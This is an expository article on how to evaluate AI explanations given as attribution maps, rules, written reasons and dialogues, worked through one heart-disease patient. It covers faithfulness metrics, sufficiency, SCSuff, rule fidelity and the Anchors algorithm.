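# Evaluating explanations given as rules, text and dialogue

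## Rules, written reasons and dialogues, and what it means for them to be good

Explainable AI is the part of machine learning research that tries to explain to people why an AI system produced a particular output. Many current systems compute their outputs from millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell why a system refused a loan or made a diagnosis just by reading those numbers. Researchers have therefore built methods that supply an explanation along with the output. One common form is the attribution map, which scores how much each input feature contributed. Explanations also come as if-then rules, as written reasons and, with the spread of chatbots, as conversations. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) describes conversation as becoming the main way AI systems explain themselves.

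Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argued that people want explanations because designers cannot specify everything a system should do or avoid. Nobody can list every way a complex system might fail or give it a complete definition of fair treatment, so someone has to examine and judge the grounds for its decisions. An explanation helps with this only if it is good, and people mean several different things by "good".

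### One patient, four explanations

A short patient record describes a man between 40 and 50 with non-anginal chest pain, which is unlike the pain that a heart short of blood typically causes. His blood pressure, cholesterol, fasting blood sugar and resting electrocardiogram are normal, and exercise brings on no angina. His ST segment, a stretch of the electrocardiogram, is flat, which can be a warning sign. A language model reads the record and answers that he does not have heart disease. The record, the answer and the written reason below come from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, in which Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models explain their own answers. The map, the rule and the dialogue were invented to go with them.

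An attribution map of this decision is a list of numbers. Non-anginal pain might get −0.30, the absence of exercise-induced angina −0.20, normal blood pressure and normal cholesterol −0.05 each, and the flat ST segment +0.10, where negative scores push towards "no heart disease". LIME, a widely used method, gets such numbers by altering the record many times, collecting the model's outputs, and fitting a weighted sum to them:

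g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d

Here z₁ is 1 if the first feature keeps its original value and 0 otherwise, and so on for the other features. The weights are the scores. The map is a claim about how much each feature mattered for this man. It is unclear how far it applies to the next patient, and readers can easily assume too much. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, describe a map for a film review that scored the word "not" as positive. That was right for "not bad", but a reader who applied that score to another review would get that one wrong.

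A rule for the same decision might run: if the chest pain is non-anginal and exercise brings on no angina, the model answers "no heart disease". The method of Ribeiro and colleagues searches for rules of this kind, which they call anchors. A rule A is an anchor for the record x if

P( f(z) = f(x) | A(z) = 1 ) ≥ τ

where f is the model, z is another record that meets the rule's conditions, and τ is a threshold that they set at 0.95. So the rule does make a claim about other patients: at least 95% of those who meet both conditions get the same answer. "Other patients" has a technical meaning here. For tabular data, the method holds the features in the rule fixed and draws the rest of the row from a dataset, so the 95% depends on which dataset that is. The rule also has a visible edge, since it claims nothing about a patient with typical angina. What it lacks is a ranking. *Local Additive Feature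 Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey, treats anchors as a boundary case because they attach no number to each feature, and a reader cannot tell from the rule which of the two conditions weighed more.

The written reason is longer. It puts the type of chest pain first, explaining that non-anginal pain is less typical of a heart short of blood, and describes the normal test results as reassuring. According to this explanation, a flat ST segment can indicate trouble, but "in isolation" it carries little weight given the rest of the record. The explanation also cites the man's sex and middle age as reasons his risk is not very low. A list of the five most important factors follows, but it omits age, sex and the ST segment.

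Text can express things that a weighted sum cannot, such as a finding that matters only in combination with certain others. But it is much vaguer about which cases it covers. The remark that non-anginal pain lowers the probability of heart disease could be a general truth of cardiology, a description of how this model treats all patients, or a comment on this man. The written reason also counts his normal blood pressure and cholesterol as reassuring, but it gives no weights or thresholds for working out how the model would answer if his blood pressure were high and his cholesterol borderline high. Mayne and colleagues gave other language models this altered patient and the original reason, and had them guess the model's new answer.

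In a dialogue of three turns, counting each question and its answer as one, a doctor first asks which finding counted most, and the system names the type of chest pain. The doctor asks whether high blood pressure would have changed the answer. The system runs the model on the altered record and reports that it would not. The doctor then asks about a patient of 65, and the system reports that the answer becomes "heart disease". The content of this explanation depends on the doctor's questions, and a doctor who stopped after the second answer would not have learned that age can change the result. Many people do stop early. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), where people questioned a language model about computer-generated plans, the median conversation was one question and one response. The average was 4.3 turns, with questions and answers counted separately.

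How a system gets its answers also affects how they can be evaluated. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) built a conversational explainer in which a language model only interprets the question and picks an explanation method. Ordinary code then runs that method on the model being explained, so an evaluator can check the choice of method and the computation separately. When a chatbot explains its own answer by writing more text, there may be no computation to check.

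### Reach and timing

All four explanations are local, meaning that each concerns one decision. A global explanation describes general patterns in a model's behaviour. The heart-disease tutorial in *Editable XAI* (2026) includes the global statement that all people older than 60 have a high risk, whatever else their records contain. Anchors don't fit neatly into either category, since they start from one patient and end with a claim about many.

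Some explanations are surrogates, simple models that imitate a complex one. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to measure explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) count as surrogates both decision trees that copy a whole model and LIME's weighted sums, which copy it only near one input. An attribution map can therefore be a surrogate in list form. Ribeiro and colleagues object to global surrogates, those that copy the whole model, because a simple model cannot capture everything a complex one does and the reader does not know where the imitation fails.

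Surrogates are convenient to evaluate because they produce their own outputs. A researcher can run the surrogate and the model on the same patients and count how often they agree, which is called fidelity. A written explanation can't be run, so a person or another language model has to read it and work out what it implies for the next patient. The reader's own knowledge of cardiology then affects the measurement.

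Explanations also differ in when they are produced. LIME and Anchors explain a model that has already been trained. So does a separate text generator that learns from explanations people wrote, but nothing guarantees that its text describes the model at all. When a language model explains its own answer, the prompt determines whether the explanation or the answer comes first, and Mayne and colleagues varied this order at random. An explanation that comes first can affect the answer, because the model generates the answer with that text in its context. An explanation that comes second cannot have affected the answer, though it may still correctly describe what did.

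Reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that many language models write before answering, belong with the explanations that come first, but their position does not prove that they influence the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short and checked whether the answer changed. Where it stayed the same, the model had plausibly settled on the answer before writing its reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that asking for an explanation can also make a language model's predictions worse. A doctor who asks for reasons up front may therefore get an explanation of a different decision from the one the model would have made if it had not been asked for them.

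### Faithful, plausible, understood, useful

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people. Both terms were already in use when Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers must define and measure them separately. They criticized many papers for conflating the two or not saying which one they were testing. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason, and assumes the reason describes how the model reached its prediction. A plausible but unfaithful reason may be the worst outcome in this case, because it has legal consequences.

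Mayne and colleagues illustrate faithfulness with two patients who differ only in age and get different answers. If the model's answer for our heart patient also depends on his age, as in the invented dialogue, then the written reason is misleading because it mentions age as background and leaves it off the list of main factors, even though its cardiology is reasonable. Conversely, suppose the model had answered "no" because records in this layout mostly came from healthy people. An explanation that reported this would be faithful and easy to follow, but a doctor would find it absurd.

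Plausibility varies with the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson, while a doctor spots the faulty reasoning. A fluent explanation can also be implausible. For example, a prompt in *Rethinking Explainable Disease Prediction* (2025) includes a readable sample explanation that lists a patient's high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes and several other risk factors, then concludes that he has no heart disease without giving a reason.

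Jacovi and Goldberg think people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because anyone who knew the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject comparing explanations with reasons that humans wrote, since a model can go wrong on grounds no human would give. This is a strong argument against asking doctors whether an explanation looks right. Researchers could still give people the explanation and a new patient, have them predict the model's answer, and check the prediction against the model. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss this as a way to assess the fidelity of explanations that a computer cannot run.

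Such a test comes close to measuring the third quality, comprehension, which is what a person can correctly infer about the model after receiving the explanation. Comprehension is measured with questions or tasks, because a feeling of having understood is poor evidence. An explanation can be faithful without helping the reader understand the model. A printout of every multiplication the model performed on the man's record would be accurate, but no doctor could use it to predict the next answer. Readers can also predict well from an unfaithful explanation. If the model relies on age but the explanation cites blood pressure, which tends to rise with age, readers will often predict the model's answers correctly while misunderstanding what it relies on.

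That possibility matters because there is no agreed definition of a model's "reasoning process" to compare explanations with. Mayne and colleagues instead hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This makes faithfulness measurable, but the problem with age and blood pressure remains unless the test patients include some whose blood pressure is unusual for their age.

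People can understand an explanation without understanding the model. Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people about explanations of credit decisions. Participants generally read the explanations correctly, but when they wanted information an explanation did not contain, they often made up an answer without noticing. For example, they treated the shape of a curve that plotted how the prediction changed with one feature as evidence of how important that feature was.

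Finally, an explanation is useful if people do a task better with it than without it. Jacovi and Goldberg use a thought experiment to show that a useful explanation need not be faithful. A system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the model when the highlights look sensible and distrust it when they look silly, so their decisions improve. They learn when to believe the model but nothing about how it works. More often, people understand an explanation but it doesn't help them. For example, a doctor may understand the rule about chest pain perfectly and still gain nothing from it because they had already decided that the man was healthy.

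Herrewijnen and colleagues insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The punctuation example is consistent with this claim, though it seems to contradict it. The trick helps only while good-looking highlights accompany correct answers, and relying on it isn't safe because a user has no way to see when that stops.

Jacovi and Goldberg also ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information. It will be wrong for some inputs, and finding one of them is easy and proves little. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a region of inputs, such as middle-aged men with non-anginal pain.

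### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim introduced the usual way of classifying evaluations, by who takes part and what they do. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, cardiologists diagnose patients with and without the explanation, and the experimenter counts their errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim think an important baseline is how much a human expert's explanation would have helped.

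Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task, so that laypeople can replace scarce specialists. In forward simulation, participants get an explanation and a record and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is medically correct. In counterfactual simulation, they work out what would have to change in the record for the model's output to change from "no" to "yes". Functionally grounded evaluation has no participants. The researcher computes a formal property of the explanation, such as the number of conditions in a rule, and uses it as a proxy for quality.

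These levels do not correspond exactly to the four qualities. The simulation tasks measure comprehension, but Doshi-Velez and Kim group them with a test in which people pick the better of two explanations, which measures plausibility. Faithfulness has no clear place in the scheme. They define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and a fluent but false explanation could meet that definition.

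Tests without people are cheap, and Doshi-Velez and Kim thought them most appropriate where earlier human experiments had already validated that kind of model. The unequal treatment of different forms of explanation is also most visible in these tests. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups, 25 of which apply to attribution maps. The literature directly supports 11 groups for surrogates, which include rule sets, and two for written explanations. The reviewers think adaptation could raise those counts to 21 and 17, but they found no reported use of the additional metrics on these forms. None of the 41 groups is specific to written explanations, and the five types of explanation in their scheme do not include dialogue.

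## What carries over from attribution maps in theory

Researchers usually test an attribution map by changing parts of the input and recording how the model's score responds. Let s(x) be the score that the model gives its own answer on the input x, such as the strength of its support for "no heart disease" in the man with chest pain. Let R be the set of features that the explanation singles out. For a map, R is normally the few features with the highest scores. Two common metrics, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020, are

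sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R deleted)

A low sufficiency score is the good result, confusingly, because it means that the named features are enough to keep the answer in place. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the answer suffers without them. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses the numbers in the map as well as their order:

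infidelity = E[ ( φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )² ]

Here φ is the list of scores in the map, I is a random change to the input, and φ·I is the drop in the model's score that the map predicts for that change. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions, so lower is better.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example with four features in which these metrics conflict. The numbers below are from the paper, and the feature names are added from the heart record. The model's score for "no heart disease" is 20 when all four findings are present. Removing only the type of chest pain lowers the score by 12, removing only the absence of exercise-induced angina lowers it by 3, removing only normal blood pressure lowers it by 2, and removing only normal cholesterol lowers it by 1. The score also depends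 on which findings are combined. It is 1 with just the pain and exercise findings, 7 with just exercise and blood pressure, 6 with just blood pressure and cholesterol, and 5 with just pain and cholesterol.

| Map (pain, exercise, pressure, cholesterol) | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | pain, exercise | 0 | 19 | 14 |
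| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | exercise, pressure | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | pressure, cholesterol | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Map A matches the four single-feature drops exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But keeping only its top two features gives a score of 1, so its sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19, the worst of the three. Map B's errors on the four drops are 10, 1, 1 and 0. Its infidelity is the mean of their squares, 25.5, yet it has the best sufficiency.

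Each pair of metrics ranks some pair of maps in opposite orders. Infidelity and sufficiency disagree about A and B, infidelity and comprehensiveness about A and C, and sufficiency and comprehensiveness about B and C. Every model score used in the calculation is known, so measurement error doesn't cause these disagreements. The example proves that such reversals can happen, but it doesn't show how often they do.

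### The choices inside a metric

To explain the reversals, Shanklin and colleagues write every metric in one form:

faithfulness = 𝒜 over ω ~ ν of ℓ(ω; s)

The distribution ν generates the comparison inputs, ℓ is a rule for assessing how the model's score responds to each comparison, and 𝒜 combines the assessments into one number. For infidelity, the comparisons are random changes to the input, ℓ is the negative squared prediction error, and 𝒜 averages the results. Comprehensiveness has a single comparison, the input without R, and ℓ is the drop in score. Shanklin and colleagues rebuilt eight published metrics this way, and each reconstruction ranks explanations in the same order as the original.

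They conclude that the metrics judge accuracy against the model's behaviour but test different claims. Highlighting a set of features could mean that the answer depends on those features or that they are enough to produce it, and the highlighting doesn't show which. They also show, using the notices that US lenders send after refusing credit, that someone has to decide what an explanation will be taken to claim in a given use.

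Their analysis covers only attribution maps and selected features, although they think something similar may work for counterfactual explanations. We can still try it on a rule. An anchor comes with its comparison inputs (cases that meet its conditions), its assessment (same answer or not) and its way of combining them (a share of at least 95%). In that sense a rule is less ambiguous than a map. An evaluator could still compute comprehensiveness for the man's rule by changing his type of chest pain, but the result would not count for or against the rule, because it applies only to patients who meet its conditions and doesn't imply that the answer would change for anyone else.

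### Why deletion has no equivalent for a sentence

Comprehensiveness requires a set R of input features, and the written reason for the heart patient does not supply one. It describes his normal test results as reassuring, which could mean all of them or mainly one. It plays down the flat ST segment, so if deleting that finding changed the answer, this would be evidence against the explanation. The remark that non-anginal pain is less typical of a heart short of blood is general cardiology, not something in the record, so there is nothing to delete. Deleting the remark from the explanation wouldn't help, because the explanation isn't part of the input. Infidelity is even harder to apply, because the text contains no numbers to use as φ.

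Evaluators can get around this by making the model pick its reasons from a list. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had eight language models match synthetic clients with financial advisors and rate how risky synthetic prompts were, citing the three most influential factors each time. When the models could word the factors freely, the factors they cited varied a lot between repeated queries. A fixed list of feature names cut the instability score on the advisor task from 0.929 to 0.235.

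With the names fixed, Pawar and colleagues could measure a factor's necessity by changing it alone and counting how often the answer changed. They could measure its sufficiency by masking all the other factors and counting how often the answer stayed the same. In 57.6% of advisor recommendations, at least one factor the model had not cited scored higher on necessity than the weakest factor it had cited. The two measures also ranked the cited factors differently. Within the advisor task, their rankings correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model, so the criteria also disagree outside constructed examples.

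This is a sound test of a list of three names, but it does not test anything else a sentence can express, such as combinations, thresholds, and factors mentioned only as background.

Deletion has problems even where it is possible. In the sufficiency test for advisors, a client profile had 17 of its 18 fields marked as unknown, which no real profile would. Hase, Xie and Bansal argued in 2021 that models have not learned to handle inputs with features removed, so a model's response to them may be poor evidence of how it treats normal inputs. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues still list this problem as a major concern in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. A definition of sufficiency that did not require deletion would therefore help with maps as well as with text.

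### Other inputs with the same explanation

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, supplied one. Instead of mutilating an input, they look at other inputs as they occur in practice. If a model labels a photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra, other photographs with zebras should get the same label. Their sufficiency is the share that do:

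sufficiency of e at x = P( f(x′) = f(x) | e applies to x′ )

For this score, unlike the deletion score above, higher is better. Its companion measure, consistency, is the same share computed only over inputs that received the explanation e, even if e also applies to others.

For an anchor, this sufficiency is the probability in the rule's definition. Suppose 20 other patients in a hospital's files meet the conditions of the man's rule and 18 of them get "no heart disease". The estimate is 0.90, below the 0.95 that Ribeiro and colleagues require. Attribution maps fit this definition less well because nobody can say which other patients a LIME map applies to, so Dasgupta and colleagues analyse only the consistency of maps.

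Text is even harder to evaluate, because a person has to judge whether a paragraph "applies" to another patient, and the same paragraph rarely appears twice. If every patient gets a unique text, each group of patients with the same explanation has one member, so consistency is always 1 and meaningless. Dasgupta and colleagues prove more generally that nobody can verify the faithfulness of explanations by sampling unless many inputs share an explanation. In line with this, *DISCRET* (2024), a later paper on explaining estimates of treatment effects, reports this kind of sufficiency only for methods that produce rules.

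Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, get past the problem of unique texts with a small change of wording. They consider other inputs that *could have* received the explanation, instead of inputs that did. One way to write their condition is

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x′) p(x′ | e) dx′

The left side is the model's distribution over answers for the original input. The right side averages the model's answers over other inputs x′, weighted by how probable each one is given the explanation e. If the two sides match, the explanation contains enough information to determine the output. When e is a set of selected features, the x′ are inputs with the same values for those features, so the older notion is a special case. The condition doesn't require e to be a list of features, so e can also be a paragraph of text.

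The term p(x′ | e) depends on the input distribution, and this leads to their theorem. If the model's output varies across the inputs compatible with an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient under one input distribution and insufficient under another.

The heart patient shows how the same written reason for the same model can be sufficient in one population and insufficient in another. Suppose his reason had mentioned only non-anginal pain and normal tests, and that the model answers "no heart disease" for such patients under 60 and "heart disease" for those 60 or older. In a clinic where everyone is under 60, all patients who fit the reason get "no", so the reason is sufficient. In a clinic where 40% of those patients are 60 or older, only 60% get "no", and the reason is insufficient. The verdict is the same for every population only when the model gives the same answer to every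 input that fits the explanation.

Dasgupta and colleagues had already noted that their measures depend on the data. Their example is an animal recognizer whose explanations ignore marsupials, which may be reasonable in North America but not in Australia. For patient records, there is an obvious place to get the data. A chatbot answering a one-off question has no such pool of alternatives, so an evaluator who wants to apply the condition has to create one.

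### Letting the model write the alternatives

Nguyen and colleagues have the model create it. Their metric, SCSuff (for self-consistent sufficiency), works as follows:

1. The model answers the original input under a task prompt.
2. An explanation prompt gets it to explain that answer.
3. An alteration prompt presents the explanation, and the model writes alternative inputs to fit it.
4. The model answers each alternative under the original task prompt, and an information-theoretic score compares the new distributions over answers with the original one.

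Nguyen and colleagues point out that earlier tests for written explanations were narrower in scope. Evaluators who plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the explanation mentions it can detect only the failures they thought of beforehand. Another approach compares attribution maps of the answer and the explanation but does not assess the explanation's content.

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, language models' explanations were generally insufficient, even in what the researchers call a favourable setting, where the models chose the alternatives themselves. SCSuff agreed with targeted input-change tests where both applied. Scores correlated only weakly with model size, accuracy or output entropy, though an earlier abstract of the work, titled *Sufficiency is Relative*, described them as "uncorrelated". The model's internal state at the final token was enough to predict which explanations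 would score at the top and bottom.

There is a good argument for having the model write its own test cases. Written reasons are vague, and the model's interpretation of its own reason is about as charitable as possible. If the model describes a patient who fits its explanation and then gives a different answer for that patient, it is hard to maintain that the explanation was complete.

A high score is less convincing. When an explanation ends with "so heart disease is unlikely", the model can describe patients who are obviously healthy, and it will give them all the same answer regardless of what led to the original answer. If it describes only middle-aged patients, the test won't reveal the influence of age.

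Low scores can mislead too, because the model may write alternatives that do not fit the explanation. Some evidence comes from a related task in which a model alters an input to change its own answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, in *LLMs Don’t Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether such alterations changed the answer and whether they were no larger than necessary. The alterations usually changed the answer, but the paper concludes that these self-generated counterfactuals are unreliable overall. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) is more encouraging. Larger models more often succeeded in changing their own predictions, and the altered inputs stayed close to the originals at every model size.

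This second finding, together with the SCSuff results, makes bad test cases a less likely explanation for the low scores. If poorly written alternatives were the main problem, larger models should do clearly better on SCSuff, and they don't. The inference is loose, because crossing a decision boundary on purpose and staying within an explanation are different skills. A more direct check would be to have a separate reader confirm that each alternative fits the explanation, or to rerun the comparison with real records where they exist.

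SCSuff also doesn't fit well into the framework of Shanklin and colleagues. They require that, once the input and explanation are fixed, comparison inputs be chosen without further use of the model's scores, so that the choice of comparisons stays separate from the assessment of the response. With SCSuff, the model under test writes the comparisons. That may be an acceptable drawback in a metric that can handle free text, but a difference in SCSuff between two models then reflects both their explanations and the hypothetical patients they generate.

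Readers also need to check what a paper means by "sufficiency". In *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026) use it for whether an explanation supports the correct answer. They find that explanations often still do this when shortened, up to a point. When the model is wrong, sufficiency in this sense is close to the opposite of faithfulness, because an explanation that leads to the right answer cannot fully account for why the model gave the wrong one.

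### Which metrics transfer

Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 1,459 papers and counted 17 groups of metrics as potentially applicable to written explanations. Only two of these groups have documented use on text. The reviewers judged the other 15 to have "unreported but plausible applicability", and most of the work of adapting them to text remains to be done.

Guided perturbation, in which evaluators remove features in the explanation's order of importance, is the second-largest group in the review, with 75 references. It has no mark for rules or text, not even the weaker one. The table below sorts the main tests by what each would need to carry over, and in places it goes beyond the review.

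| Test | Rules | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Transfers: count the conditions | Transfers: count the words |
| Stability under small input changes | Transfers, given a way to compare two rules | Needs a measure of whether two texts mean the same |
| Randomizing the model | Transfers | Needs a new definition for self-explanations |
| Sufficiency | Transfers as the precision of the rule | Needs a new definition, such as SCSuff |
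| Comprehensiveness | Can be computed, but tests a claim the rule does not make | Does not transfer unless someone first turns the text into features |
| Infidelity | Does not transfer: no scores | Does not transfer: no scores |

Explanation size is the easiest measure to carry over from attribution maps, although it is less informative for text. A rule with two conditions is simpler than one with eight, but a long paragraph may be easier to follow than a terse one.

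Stability is one of the two groups with documented use on text. An evaluator changes the input slightly and checks whether the explanation changes more than it should. To compare two attribution maps, the evaluator can subtract one list of numbers from the other. Written reasons are harder to compare, because two of them can share hardly any words and mean the same thing, or differ only in that one says "normal" and the other "high" and mean opposite things. The result therefore depends on what the evaluator uses to measure their similarity, which is usually another model.

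In a randomization test, the evaluator replaces the model's learned numbers with random ones and checks whether the explanation changes. The review counts this test as adaptable to text. That seems right for a separate text generator. If it gives the same reason after someone has scrambled the heart-disease model, the reason was not about that model. The test is close to useless for self-explanations, because the same model writes both the answer and the explanation. Scrambling the model turns the explanation into gibberish, so any self-explanation passes.

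The count of 17 is too generous there but too strict elsewhere. The review marks its sufficiency group as suitable only for explanations based on higher-level concepts. Yet the review's companion website includes the method of Dasgupta and colleagues in its description of that group, and their paper applies the method to rules. Nguyen and colleagues have since extended the idea to text.

How to evaluate a dialogue depends largely on where its answers come from. Dembinsky and colleagues do not count a text as a natural language explanation if it only describes an attribution map in words, and they recommend evaluating the map itself. The same advice suits a conversational system like that of Xuan and colleagues, where ordinary code computes each explanation, though someone must also check that the wording preserves the result. When a chatbot generates its answers without such code, an evaluator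 could in principle treat the whole transcript as e in the condition of Nguyen and colleagues. But the transcript also depends on what the user asked, so a low score might be due to a question the user left out.

### Random variation and sensitivity to wording

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue in their July 2026 position paper that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. Tests that alter the input rest on assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, including that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, and that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. Language models give different answers and explanations to the same prompt on different runs, and removing a comma can change an answer. So if an evaluator raises the man's blood pressure in the record and the answer changes, the cause might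 be the blood pressure, the new wording or chance.

The best reply is that an evaluator can measure chance and wording and subtract them. Let y be the original answer and x′ the altered record. The quantity of interest is then

effect = P( f(x′) ≠ y ) − P( f(x) ≠ y )

If the answer differs in 10% of runs with the unaltered record and 45% with the altered one, the alteration accounts for 35 percentage points. To control for wording, the evaluator replaces the unaltered record with paraphrases that keep all its facts.

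Pawar and colleagues did part of this. They set the models' temperature to 0, which removes most of the deliberate randomness in generating text, and ran every altered input three times. In the task of rating risky prompts, they also replaced a risky passage with another expression of the same kind of risk. This changed the rating in about 31% of trials, with almost no difference between risks the model had cited first, second or third. Replacing the first-cited risk with a strongly contrasting passage changed the rating in 70.6% of trials.

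Both sides can cite these figures. Rewording alone changed the rating in nearly a third of trials, although this includes changes of only one point on a five-point scale, and some rewordings may have made the risk more or less severe. The effect of the content was still well above this background rate, at least for the first-cited factor. Pawar and colleagues do not subtract the background rate from their necessity scores, so the scores for lower-ranked factors may be mostly noise.

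Some metrics also don't need the assumptions about reasoning. Sufficiency, as Dasgupta or Nguyen define it, is a claim about outputs, and SCSuff compares whole distributions over answers, so it includes random variation in what it measures. Sensitivity to wording isn't necessarily a measurement error either. If a comma changes whether the model diagnoses heart disease, an explanation that cites only the type of chest pain is incomplete.

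Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend that evaluators account for random variation and treat prompt sensitivity as a separate source of it. Repeated runs and paraphrase controls do this, so the objection rules out tests that rely on one run and one altered input, but not testing in general. Their concern about synthetic inputs is harder to address. Text written by a language model may contain patterns that affect how models respond to it, including a preference for their own writing. Repeating the test does not help because this bias is present in every run. SCSuff is especially vulnerable because the model under test writes all the alternatives.

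## Measuring how well rules agree with the model

A computer can apply rules to the same patients as the model, so researchers have developed several metrics that compare their outputs. These metrics are simple to calculate but easy to misread.

### Precision, coverage and fidelity

Suppose a hospital runs the heart-disease model on 1,000 patients. The rule for the man with chest pain is that if the pain is non-anginal and exercise brings on no angina, the model predicts "no heart disease". The rule applies to 200 of the patients, and the model makes that prediction for 190 of them. The rule's precision is 190/200 = 95%, and its coverage is 200/1,000 = 20%. Precision is the same measure as Dasgupta and colleagues' sufficiency. With only 200 cases, the precision estimate is rough, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 97%.

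One rule leaves 800 of the 1,000 patients without an explanation. Describing the whole model takes several rules, plus a default answer for patients who fit none of them. If the full list gives the same answer as the model for 880 patients, its fidelity is 88%. The number of rules and the average number of conditions per rule indicate how much there is to read. Overlap is the share of patients who fit more than one rule. If a second rule applies to 150 patients, 30 of whom also fit the first, the two rules overlap on 3% of patients and together cover 32%.

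None of these figures depends on who actually has heart disease. Accuracy on the true diagnoses is a separate quantity, and fidelity only limits it loosely. For a yes-or-no question, if the rules have fidelity F and the model has accuracy A, then

F + A − 1 ≤ accuracy of the rules ≤ 1 − |F − A|

The lower limit on the rules' accuracy assumes that their fidelity (F) and the model's accuracy (A) add up to at least 1. With a fidelity of 88% and a model that is right for 80% of patients, the rules could be right for anywhere between 68% and 92%. At the upper end, they differ from the model only where the model is wrong. They would then diagnose better than the model, but each difference still makes them a less faithful explanation of the model.

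Fidelity and accuracy on the true labels often rise and fall together. In *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, Vilone and Longo (2021) ran five rule-extraction methods on neural networks for 15 datasets and found a strong correlation between the two. They attributed this to the accuracy of the networks, 12 of which were right more than 70% of the time. Rules that copy a mostly correct model will be mostly correct. People most need explanations when a model is inaccurate, and the correlation would be weaker in that case.

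### When the model nearly always gives one answer

Suppose the model predicts "no heart disease" for 900 of the 1,000 patients. A single rule that predicts this for everyone has a fidelity of 90%, higher than the full list's 88%, even though it explains nothing about the model's predictions.

One correction is to compute agreement separately for each of the model's answers and average the results. Say the full list matches the model on 800 of the 900 "no" patients and 80 of the 100 "yes" patients. Its balanced agreement is then (88.9% + 80%)/2, or about 84%, while the constant rule gets (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%. Another correction is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

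κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The full list gives "no" for 820 patients and the model gives "no" for 900, so chance agreement is 0.82 × 0.90 + 0.18 × 0.10 = 0.756.

| | Constant rule | Full list |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 90% | 88% |
| Balanced agreement | 50% | 84% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.51 |

*Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules* (Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis, 2024) reports a set of 74 rules that agreed with the model on 99% of cases in a real dataset, mc1, but had an AUC of 0.49. AUC is the chance that the rules rank a random case from one class above a random case from the other, so guessing would score 0.5. Judged by agreement alone, these rules would look like a nearly perfect copy of the model.

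The precision of a single rule should also be compared with how often the model gives that answer overall. If the model answers "no" for 90% of all patients, a "no" rule with 95% precision is five percentage points better than always guessing "no". A "yes" rule with the same precision would be far more informative, because only 10% of patients get that answer.

### How Anchors builds a rule

Anchors, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, doesn't measure precision on a hospital's files. It starts from one record and makes altered copies. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, set out the procedure, which for the heart patient would go like this:

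1. The algorithm turns the man's record into a list of possible conditions, such as "the pain is non-anginal" and "blood pressure is normal".
2. It starts with an empty rule, which applies to everyone, and forms a candidate rule from each condition.
3. For each candidate, it generates records that keep the man's values for the features in the rule and vary the others. It runs the model on them. The share that get his answer is the estimated precision.
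4. If any candidate reaches the threshold, usually 95%, the algorithm returns the one with the highest coverage. Otherwise it keeps the most precise candidate, adds each remaining condition to it in turn, and goes back to step 3.

With invented numbers, "non-anginal pain" might reach 86% precision in the first round and "no exercise-induced angina" 82%. The algorithm keeps the first, finds that adding the second raises precision to 96%, and stops. Each added condition tends to raise precision and can only lower coverage. The full method keeps several promising rules after each round, because the best pair of conditions may not include the best single condition.

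Step 3 takes most of the computation, because estimating precision closely requires many samples. If 96 of 100 altered records keep the answer, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 98%, and even 960 out of 1,000 leaves a range of about 94.6% to 97%. To limit the number of model runs, Anchors uses a sampling algorithm called KL-LUCB, which keeps an upper and a lower bound on each candidate's precision and draws new samples mainly for candidates that could still be selected.

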